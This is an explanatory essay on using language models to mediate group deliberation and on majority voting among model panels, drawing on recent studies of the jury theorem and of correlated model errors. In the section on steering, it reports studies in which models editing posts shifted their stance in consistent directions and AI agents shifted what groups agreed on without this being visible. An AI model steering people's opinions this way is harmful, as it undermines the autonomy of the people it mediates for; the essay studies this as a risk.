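Unlike the imaginary delegates in a moral parliament, real people who disagree can talk to one another. Deliberation can change their views and produce options that nobody had listed, which a vote on a fixed list cannot do. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz et al., 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Voters could not choose anything in between, even if more of them would have supported it.

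Suppose 100 people advise a developer on how a chatbot should respond to requests for beef recipes. They rate three statements from 0 to 6.

| Statement | Rating by 51 people | Rating by 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| *Suggest*: offer a plant-based alternative | 6 | 0 |
| *Silent*: never comment on what people eat | 0 | 6 |
| *Respect*: be helpful and respectful about food | 3 | 3 |

A vote has to pick one of these three options. Deliberation might produce a fourth, such as offering an alternative only to users who mention health or the environment, which everyone might rate 5.

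*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma" of deliberation: wide participation, equal influence and careful discussion are difficult to achieve together. A national vote provides wide participation and equal influence, while a citizens' assembly, in which a small representative group discusses an issue, provides equal influence and careful discussion. Several research teams have tried to ease this conflict by having language models read everyone's opinions and draft statements for the group. No drafting method solves the separate problem of whom to invite.

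### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator at Google DeepMind and named it after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Participants never talk to each other directly. The procedure has six steps:

1. About five participants each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
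2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A personalized reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to decide which candidates the group sees.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner, and the system uses the critiques to produce revised statements.
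6. The participants rank the revised statements and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member acted as a human mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for winning statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

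Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. This could be because people like a text more after working on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system ignored some of them. Participants ranked statements higher when the system had used their critiques.

The critiques also gave minorities more influence on the wording. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Opinions still moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority side grew in 20% to 26%.

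### Whether mediation reduces division

Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the share of a group on one side of an issue from the share on the other, so a larger gap meant less division. The gap grew by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to a 60–40 split becoming 64–36. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When participants only read and rated one another's opinions, the gap did not change.

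Something besides exposure to other views therefore helped opinions converge, but it may not have been the AI. Opinions converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation itself has this effect. The AI's main advantage is that it is faster than a human mediator, taking seconds rather than minutes.

The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, over three weekly sessions. Agreement rose again, and on five of nine questions separate groups tended to shift their views in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

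The same team ran this replication. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested a different kind of system, in which a language model facilitated three-person discussions about how to allocate money to charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both with and without a facilitator, and participants felt about equally heard. The study measured satisfaction with live discussion rather than agreement with a written statement, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results. But it suggests that adding a model to a conversation is not enough to make participants more satisfied or feel more heard.

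Critics also question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus conflicts with deliberation as Habermas himself understood it. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. That is a good answer if the statement is a report on public opinion, but a weaker one if a chatbot has to act on it.

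### Slates that represent groups in proportion

*Generative social choice*, a method from Fish and colleagues, produces a short slate of statements rather than a single one. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants, so with 100 people and five statements, each represents 20 people.

A language model does two jobs. It writes statements for a given set of participants, and it predicts how any participant would rate any statement, based on a survey in which participants explain their views. The procedure then works as follows:

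1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining participants is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate, assign it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and set those people aside.
3. Repeat until the slate has five statements.

The resulting slate satisfies *balanced justified representation*, which means that no group of 20 or more people is ignored. A group is ignored if all its members rate their assigned statements below a certain level, but there is a possible statement, on the slate or not, that they would all rate at or above that level.

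To see why, suppose such a group existed and its members would all rate some statement at least 5. When the procedure first assigned one of them, the whole group was still available, so their shared statement had at least 20 ratings of 5 or more. The procedure chose a statement that did at least as well, so the member it assigned rates the chosen statement at least 5, which contradicts the assumption.

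The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best possible statement. If it underestimates the support of one person in a group of exactly 20, the group appears to have 19 members and may lose its place on the slate. In tests on opinions about abortion, predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4o were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) describes the model's performance on these tasks as reliable but imperfect.

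Fish and colleagues used the views of 100 US residents on abortion to write five statements. Three favored abortion rights, one opposed them, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. The researchers then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements, 20 to each, and 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o read all the responses and wrote five statements in one step, the figure was 78, so most of the success came from the model, not the procedure.

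The procedure left smaller groups dissatisfied than the one-step method did. With the procedure's slate, at most five people would have been better served by the same statement from the other slate, compared with nine for the one-step slate. Both numbers are well below 20, but the researchers could check only the ten statements that people had rated, while the guarantee covers every possible statement.

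### A constitution written by the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* applied a related idea to training. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis lets a group create new options, but participants don't reply to each other, so they have less opportunity to change each other's minds than they would in a discussion.

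The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275. A program sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. The researchers then scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

estimated share of group 1 that agrees × estimated share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose the groups contain 70% and 30% of the participants. If everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller group support a statement, it scores 0.60 and has 88% support overall. If 86% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would get in, even though the first has more support overall.

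*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The example shows that it is stricter than majority rule, since a minority can keep out a popular statement. But this protects only the groups that the program identifies. If 10% of participants, spread evenly across both groups, reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and gets in.

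The researchers, rather than the public, chose the cut-off. They set it so that the new constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing one, because they wanted to change the training as little as possible.

The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer. These results show that public input need not make a model worse, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow individual principles.

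### Comparing selection methods on real opinions

Group-aware consensus is a form of *bridging*, which favors statements that people on different sides approve. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared bridging with several other ways to pick a few opinions from a large collection. The comparison used Americans' written opinions on the right to protest and votes on those opinions, though a model had filled in many of the votes.

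No method was best on every measure. On the most divisive questions, picking the opinions with the most approvals left about as many people without an opinion they approved of as picking at random, or more. Bridging found the opinion with the broadest support across political groups, but it usually represented fewer people than methods based on proportional representation, and it requires data on participants' political leanings. The paper's own method, which combines balanced justified representation with a preference for dissimilar opinions, usually represented the most people when only two or three opinions could be picked.

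These findings also held on data from a UK citizens' assembly. But they come from stored votes, so they don't show how a live discussion would develop after participants saw one selection or another.

### A bland statement or two sharp ones

The beef example is hard for all these methods if nobody finds a good compromise. *Suggest* and *Silent* each satisfy about half the group, and everyone can accept *Respect*.

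The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule, which picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so it would pick *Suggest* by 51 votes to 49. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rule that lets a slight majority override everyone else is unsuitable for finding common ground. It proposes a definition of common ground based on vetoes, called the *proportional veto core*.

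Under this definition, the larger a coalition is, the more statements it can block. A coalition with a share t of the voters blocks a statement if its members all prefer a set of other statements that makes up more than

1 − t + ε

of what the language model would write. Here ε is a tolerance, which is zero in the strictest version. A coalition of 30% can therefore block a statement if its members agree that more than 70% of the alternatives are better. The *critical ε* of a statement is the smallest tolerance at which no coalition can block it, so lower values mean better common ground.

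Suppose the model writes each of the three beef statements equally often. The 49 people who dislike *Suggest* prefer two thirds of the statements to it. That exceeds the 51% threshold for a group of their size, so they can block it. The other 51 can block *Silent* in the same way. Neither side can block *Respect*, because each prefers only one third of the statements to it.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
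| Schulze rule or Borda count | *Suggest* |
| Group-aware consensus, if people agree with statements they rate 3 or more | *Respect* |
| Proportional veto core, equal frequencies | *Respect* |
| Generative social choice, slate of two | *Suggest* and *Respect* |

The slate of two surprisingly contains *Suggest* and *Respect*. Each statement has to represent 50 people, so the procedure assigns *Suggest* to 50 of its 51 supporters. That leaves the 49 supporters of *Silent* and one supporter of *Suggest*. For these 50 people, the procedure selects *Respect* because it has the highest minimum rating among them. With an even 50–50 split, the slate would contain the two sharp statements, *Suggest* and *Silent*.

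Nobody rates *Respect* 0, which is an advantage, but it leaves almost everything undecided. A chatbot that offers alternatives and one that keeps quiet could both follow it, so the developer would make the real decision while appearing to have everyone's approval. A simple check is to ask the people who endorse a statement what the chatbot should do in particular cases. If they split 51 to 49 again, they agree on the wording but not on how the chatbot should behave.

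The two sharp statements are more useful as a description of public opinion, and a developer could turn them into two settings that users choose between. If the chatbot must have a single policy, a lottery or a vote between the sharp statements at least makes it clear that one side lost.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that optimizing for the endorsement of a very large group could produce bland statements with little substance. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages. Participants could check the result at every stage, but a minority view at every table might disappear early.

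### Whether the mediating model steers the outcome

A model that writes the options and predicts the votes could push a group toward its own views. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. The researchers asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the original meaning, but the models still tended to shift the posts in consistent directions. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more favorable to every topic tested except atheism.

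Small shifts can add up when people influence one another. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' mathematical model, suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AI editing moves each expressed opinion a tenth of the way toward 1. The first edit changes 0.5 to 0.55. If people give 20% of the weight to their original opinion and 80% to what they read, opinions eventually settle at about 0.64.

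This evidence concerns edited posts, not group statements. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further toward a position when the Habermas Machine's statements leaned toward it more than the group's own opinions did. They found no significant relationship, but the estimated effect was positive. The result is therefore evidence against strong steering, though it can't rule out weak steering.

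Steering can also happen without slanted wording. If the model writes *Suggest* 60% of the time, *Silent* 30% and *Respect* 10%, the proportional veto core changes completely. The 51 supporters of *Suggest* can now block *Respect*, because they prefer 60% of the statements to it and need only 49%. The 49 supporters of *Silent* can no longer block *Suggest*, because they prefer only 40% of the statements to it. *Suggest* wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that participants must find the mix of statements broadly acceptable. One way is to draw participants at random and write a statement from each one's point of view.

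They also tested having a model write the common-ground statement itself. A language model simulated 100 voters with different backgrounds, and each method could use information about only 20 of them. The table gives the average critical ε for statements about abortion.

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto procedure | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
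| Model given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The model's statements were nearly as good as those the veto procedure selected when the voters were mixed. But when the voters were conservative, a model that knew only the topic did worse than picking a statement at random, and giving it descriptions of the voters only partly fixed the problem. The veto procedure was bound to do well on a measure it was designed to satisfy, and simulated voters may not behave like real ones. Still, the drop in the model's performance suggests that what it presents as common ground reflects an assumption about who the voters are.

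The veto procedure is also simple enough for people to run themselves. They collect a sample of statements, and a randomly chosen voter strikes out the one they like least. They repeat this step, with a new random draw each time, until one statement is left. The number of statements required depends on the tolerance, not on the size of the population, although halving the tolerance requires about four times as many.

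Human mediators have biases too, and participants considered the Habermas Machine's statements more impartial than those written by human mediators. But a biased model could push thousands of groups in the same direction, while a biased person affects only one. The model's bias might also be hard to notice. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that AI agents shifted what groups agreed on just by taking part as ordinary members, and warns that the resulting consensus may look like any other from the outside.

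The best protection is to let people overrule the model wherever it acts for them. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the model's predictions of their preferences. This matters most for people who write in nonstandard English or another language, whose views a model may predict less accurately. Fish and colleagues propose a final vote in which participants rate the slate alongside statements that other participants wrote. The group would adopt the slate only if none of these statements revealed a large subgroup that the slate had ignored.

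Such checks take time, which these systems are meant to save. *Habermolt* (2026) instead has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants can read and write only so much. That could include many more people, but those who don't take part in the deliberation themselves have no occasion to change their minds.

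## Majority votes on questions of fact

When a question has a correct answer, voters can often find it by majority vote, without discussion. For example, a developer might ask several models whether two medicines are safe to take together and adopt the majority's answer. The majority can be much more reliable than a single model, as in List and Goodin's example of 51 voters. Condorcet proved in 1785 that this holds under certain conditions, and philosophers now call the result his *jury theorem*.

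### The jury theorem

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists the theorem's premises:

- There are exactly two options, one of them is correct, and everyone votes for one.
- All voters have the same chance of being right, and it is above 50%.
- Votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p,

P(majority is right) = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

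where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. With three voters at 70% accuracy, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine voters the figure is 90.1%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows.

The result depends heavily on its premises. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%. A panel of unequal voters can also do worse than its best member. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker voters sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right.

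With more than two options, a group can vote correctly even if each voter is usually wrong. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that plurality voting helps most when wrong answers are spread out. Suppose each voter picks the correct option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. A large panel of independent voters will almost certainly choose the correct option, because each voter is twice as likely to pick it as any other. This advantage disappears if voters who are wrong tend to pick the same option.

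### The effective number of votes

Panels of language models violate the premise of independence most clearly. The *effective number of votes* measures the resulting loss of information. It is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel. To derive it, we record each vote as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and let v be the variance of one vote.

1. If n votes are independent, the share of them that is right has variance v/n. This share becomes steadier as the panel grows, which is why large majorities are reliable.
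2. If every two votes have correlation ρ, they also vary together, and the variance rises to (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).
3. A panel of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting this equal to the variance in step 2 gives

   m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are therefore worth 9/4.12, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding voters helps very little, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, about 2.6 here.

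The effective number doesn't by itself determine how often the majority is right. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, calculates this for three voters by assuming that questions differ in difficulty. On each question, every voter has the same chance of being right and votes independently, but that chance varies from question to question. Then

P(majority of three is right) = p × (p + ρ(1 − p)) × (3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)) / (1 + ρ)

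The table applies the same model to voters who are right 70% of the time on average.

| Number of voters | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 73.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 74.8% |

The correlated panel never answers more than about 75% of the questions correctly because, on the remaining quarter, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer on those questions, so voting can't remove this *systematic error*.

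### Measurements of model panels

The most detailed test is in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families labelled two sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, judging whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. They also judged which of two hypotheses better explained some observations, on another 1,000 items. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On the first set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. On the other two, it was worth 2.35 and 2.48.

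To measure how much this lowered the panels' scores, the researcher simulated panels whose members made the same kinds of mistakes as the real models at each of three difficulty levels but otherwise voted independently. The real panels scored about 8 to 22 percentage points lower than the simulated ones. They also scored well below the best single model on two of the three sets and only 0.2 points above it on the third.

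Even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. This suggests that the models' shared "errors" don't come only from ambiguous items, where the majority label may not be the correct answer. The size of the shortfall is less certain, because three levels of human disagreement are a crude measure of how hard an item is for a model. With ten levels, difficulty explained 13.5% of the gap on the first set, up from 6.8% with three.

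Asking the same model several times adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled each jury from a single model and had the jurors pick the better of two responses. On a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges, the correlation between jurors' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. One small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one juror, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This model is a poor test of the jury theorem, which predicts that adding voters who are right less than half the time makes the majority less accurate. But predictions that assumed independent errors were also typically off by 8 or 9 points across the other juries. A statistical model like the one in the table above, using the measured correlations, was typically off by less than 1 point.

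Small models show the same pattern. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), 16 small models judged whether other models' answers to test questions were correct. The researchers formed every possible jury of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference of roughly 40 out of about 65,000 judgments. The researchers identified the best jury only after seeing the results.

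Voting did clearly worse than the best model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, against 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Plurality voting can pick a right answer that only a minority chose if the wrong votes are split among several options, and here they mostly weren't. If 40% of a panel is right and 87% of the rest agree on one wrong answer, that answer wins with 52% of the vote.

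| Task | Panel | If votes were independent | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Marking test answers, best jury of three | 89.6% | 96.8% | 89.6% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | about 98% | 90.5% |

The independent figures in the last two rows follow from the models' individual accuracies.

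Zhang found a still higher correlation in stock picking. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily recommendations to buy or sell large US stocks. On 177 occasions, all three made a recommendation on the same stock and the outcome was known. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so together they were worth only 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as the average model. All three advised buying in nearly every case, so when a stock fell, all three were usually wrong. The sample is small and covers one market over nine months, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

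### When voting helps

Whether voting helps depends partly on what the vote is compared with. The 15 models that answered questions about Colombian law averaged 0.746. The vote beat that average by almost ten points, and it beat 11 of the 15 models. A developer who knows which model is best should use that one, but a developer who would otherwise pick a model at random does better with a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses this distinction to explain an apparent conflict with earlier work by Verga and colleagues, which found that panels of small models worked well.

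For three voters, Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gives an exact condition. Let B be the accuracy of the best member, D the share of questions that two members both miss, averaged over the three pairs, and F the share that all three miss. The vote is wrong when at least two members are. Adding up the pairs counts each question that all three miss three times instead of once, so the vote is wrong on a share 3D − 2F of the questions, and

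gain over the best member = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

Suppose the best of three members is right 80% of the time. If each pair is wrong together on 8% of the questions, including 4% that all three miss, the majority vote is wrong on 16%, which is 4 points better than the best member alone. If those shares are 12% and 6%, the vote is wrong on 24%, which is 4 points worse. Voting beats the best member only if the other two outvote it more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

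Kim checked how often this happens by forming every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the best member in 9.95% of trios on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that required combining several documents. On average, the vote scored 3 to 7 points lower than the best member. Kim identified the best member using the same questions, which gives that member a slight advantage that a developer wouldn't have in practice. In every trio, at least one other member correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong, but voting usually failed to use that knowledge.

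In one successful case, *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used majority voting to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. Three classifiers were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority was right 87.7% of the time. All three used the same underlying model, but one received a fixed set of examples, another received examples chosen by time, and the third processed the recording in overlapping segments.

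This case is different because the classifiers were almost equally accurate, so the weaker ones seldom outvoted the best when it was right. They also had different inputs, which led to partly different mistakes. But if their mistakes had been fully independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, so the vote gained only 1 percentage point of a possible 7 or 8.

Voting can also remove random slips by a single model. In *self-consistency*, a developer has one model work through a problem several times and takes the most common final answer. Kim notes that reports of gains from such methods usually compare the vote with the same model's baseline, not with the best available model. The method can't help if the model keeps giving the same answer. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same prediction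 in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. For the worst-served group, five runs were no better than one.

### Why models from different developers share errors

A panel of models made by different companies may still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, covered more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

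Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than the developer. Some of the pattern may come from the tests, because if an answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. In the Colombian benchmark, some of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models hadn't received, and one contained a contradictory answer option.

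*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also found little benefit from mixing models from different companies. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. A smaller panel with only the best model from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine. Yang and colleagues likewise found that juries of different models scored below the level predicted for independent voters.

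*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests three reasons why models from different developers make similar errors: the developers train on much of the same internet text, they use similar human feedback, and their models share the same basic architecture. In that study, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures overstate how alike the models are, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction.

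The best evidence for shared training text comes from *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026). Models from four developers answered the same questions about 300 writing systems, and their answers differed from the true frequencies in almost the same directions and amounts. The study attributes this to web text, which all four developers use. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it by training models on different text.

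In a simple model of a common source, each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges independently, and the leader is as accurate as the voters. Karge proves that the correlation between two votes is then π². A correlation of 0.39 would arise if each voter copied the leader about 62% of the time.

In this model, a large panel can outvote a wrong leader only if the correlation is low. If voters are right 70% of the time on their own and the leader is wrong, the share of correct votes is 0.7 × (1 − π). This exceeds one half only if π is below about 0.29, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. Above that correlation, a large enough panel follows the leader even when the leader is wrong. At a correlation of 0.39, the panel is therefore right 70% of the time, the same as the leader. The earlier model, based on varying difficulty, gave 75%. We can't tell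 from the correlation alone which figure is right, but both are far below the 100% that a large panel of independent voters would approach.

### Weighting and choosing voters

If voters are independent and a developer knows their accuracies, the best weight for a voter with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). In the earlier example, the voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and the two who are right 60% of the time get 0.41 each. The stronger voter then always decides the result, which raises the panel's accuracy from 79% to 90%. Weighting can correct for unequal accuracy, but it doesn't help if all the voters make the same mistake.

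*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this on real panels. Weighting the models by accuracy raised the score on the first set of sentence pairs from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each model's error pattern from the votes alone lowered the original score to 70.7%, probably because it wrongly treats agreement as accuracy. Across four tests, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one test but did worse than a simple majority on another.

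Removing voters sometimes worked better. The panel's accuracy on the same sentence pairs rose by 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o. Of the nine possible ways to remove one model, six improved the result. A developer would need questions with known answers to find out which model to remove, and the best choice for one task might not suit another.

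Choosing the most "diverse" models can backfire. One measure of diversity is how often at least one of two models gets a question wrong. Kim found that this measure almost perfectly tracks low average accuracy, so a developer who maximizes it will mostly select weak models. A better measure is how often both models are wrong. On two of Kim's three tests, trios with fewer shared errors clearly gained more from voting, even after Kim accounted for the best member's accuracy and the trio's average accuracy. Part of this relationship follows from the formula for the gain, so it doesn't show that diversity has a separate benefit.

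Using the single best model is often simpler, but the developer has to know which one that is. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best model varied by dataset. A vote can therefore be a reasonable way to guard against picking a weak model when a developer faces a new task and has no labeled questions. With labeled questions, the developer can compare the vote with the best model before paying for several answers to every query.

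The city council case suggests that giving voters different evidence is more promising than reweighting votes that share the same errors. For the medicines, one model might search medical databases while another reads the product labels. If such changes cut the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20, nine models would be worth about 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

### What a split vote means

Companies already offer tools that query several models at once. Microsoft's Researcher agent, which uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, can produce multiple reports on the same question through a feature called Model Council. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, the feature is limited to members of an early-access program. Perplexity has a feature with the same name. According to Castellano's help article *What is Model Council?*, three models answer the question, and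 another combines their answers and shows where they agree and differ. Neither company describes its feature as a vote, and users still have to decide what to make of any disagreement.

Disagreement doesn't mean that a panel has failed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, define *visible dissent* as a vote with at least two advisers on each side. For K independent advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, its probability is

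1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

If nine independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time, but at least two advisers will dissent from it 80% of the time. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet users will still see at least two dissenters 61% of the time.

As a panel grows, both a correct majority and visible dissent become nearly certain. Sasahara and colleagues show that the correct majority approaches certainty faster only if advisers are right more than 80% of the time. If each of K advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^K, and the chance of near-unanimity, meaning no visible dissent, shrinks roughly like p^K. These rates are equal when 4q = p, which gives p = 0.8. Below that accuracy,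 visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, at 14 advisers if they are right 70% of the time and at 6 if they are right 60% of the time.

The size of the split still matters. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, each extra vote in the majority's lead multiplies the odds in its favor by p/q, where p is an adviser's chance of being right and q its chance of being wrong. At 70% accuracy, a 5–4 majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single adviser, but a 7–2 majority is right about 99% of the time. Users are therefore right to trust a narrow majority less than a wide one. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious risk. A developer might reasonably require more than a bare majority before telling someone that two medicines are safe together.

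A unanimous vote among real models can be more misleading than a split one, because it can suggest much more certainty than it should. If the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had voted independently at their average accuracy, they would have agreed unanimously on about 3% of the first set of sentence pairs. They did so on 32%. Some of those items were easy, but 9.1% of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Unanimous answers were still safer to accept than split ones, since the majority was right only 63% of the time when at least one model disagreed.

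## Discussion among models before they answer

A vote counts answers, not the reasons for them. Suppose two of three models answer that a pair of medicines is safe, and the third answers that it is unsafe because of a warning on a label. "Safe" wins by two votes to one. In *multi-agent debate*, several models read one another's answers and revise their own before they vote, so the warning could change the result. Despite the name, the models don't have to take opposite sides, and no judge picks a winner.

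Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set out its steps:

1. Each model answers the question separately and explains its reasoning.
2. Each model then receives the other models' answers and reasoning along with its own. A prompt tells it to treat them as "additional advice" and to give an updated answer.
3. The models repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
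4. The answer that most models give in the last round wins.

Researchers call the participants *agents*. They are often copies of a single model, and the copies can give different answers because each one samples its words at random.

Collecting several answers could improve accuracy, and so could letting the models communicate. Comparing the final result with one model's answer can't separate these two effects. A better comparison is with a vote on the answers from step 1, which the models give before they communicate.

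### What discussion adds to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five agents on seven sets of test questions. The table shows the average accuracy of two small models when all the agents read each other's answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
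| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Most of the gap for Qwen comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods tied at about 73%. For Llama, the vote led by about 2.5 points even with arithmetic excluded.

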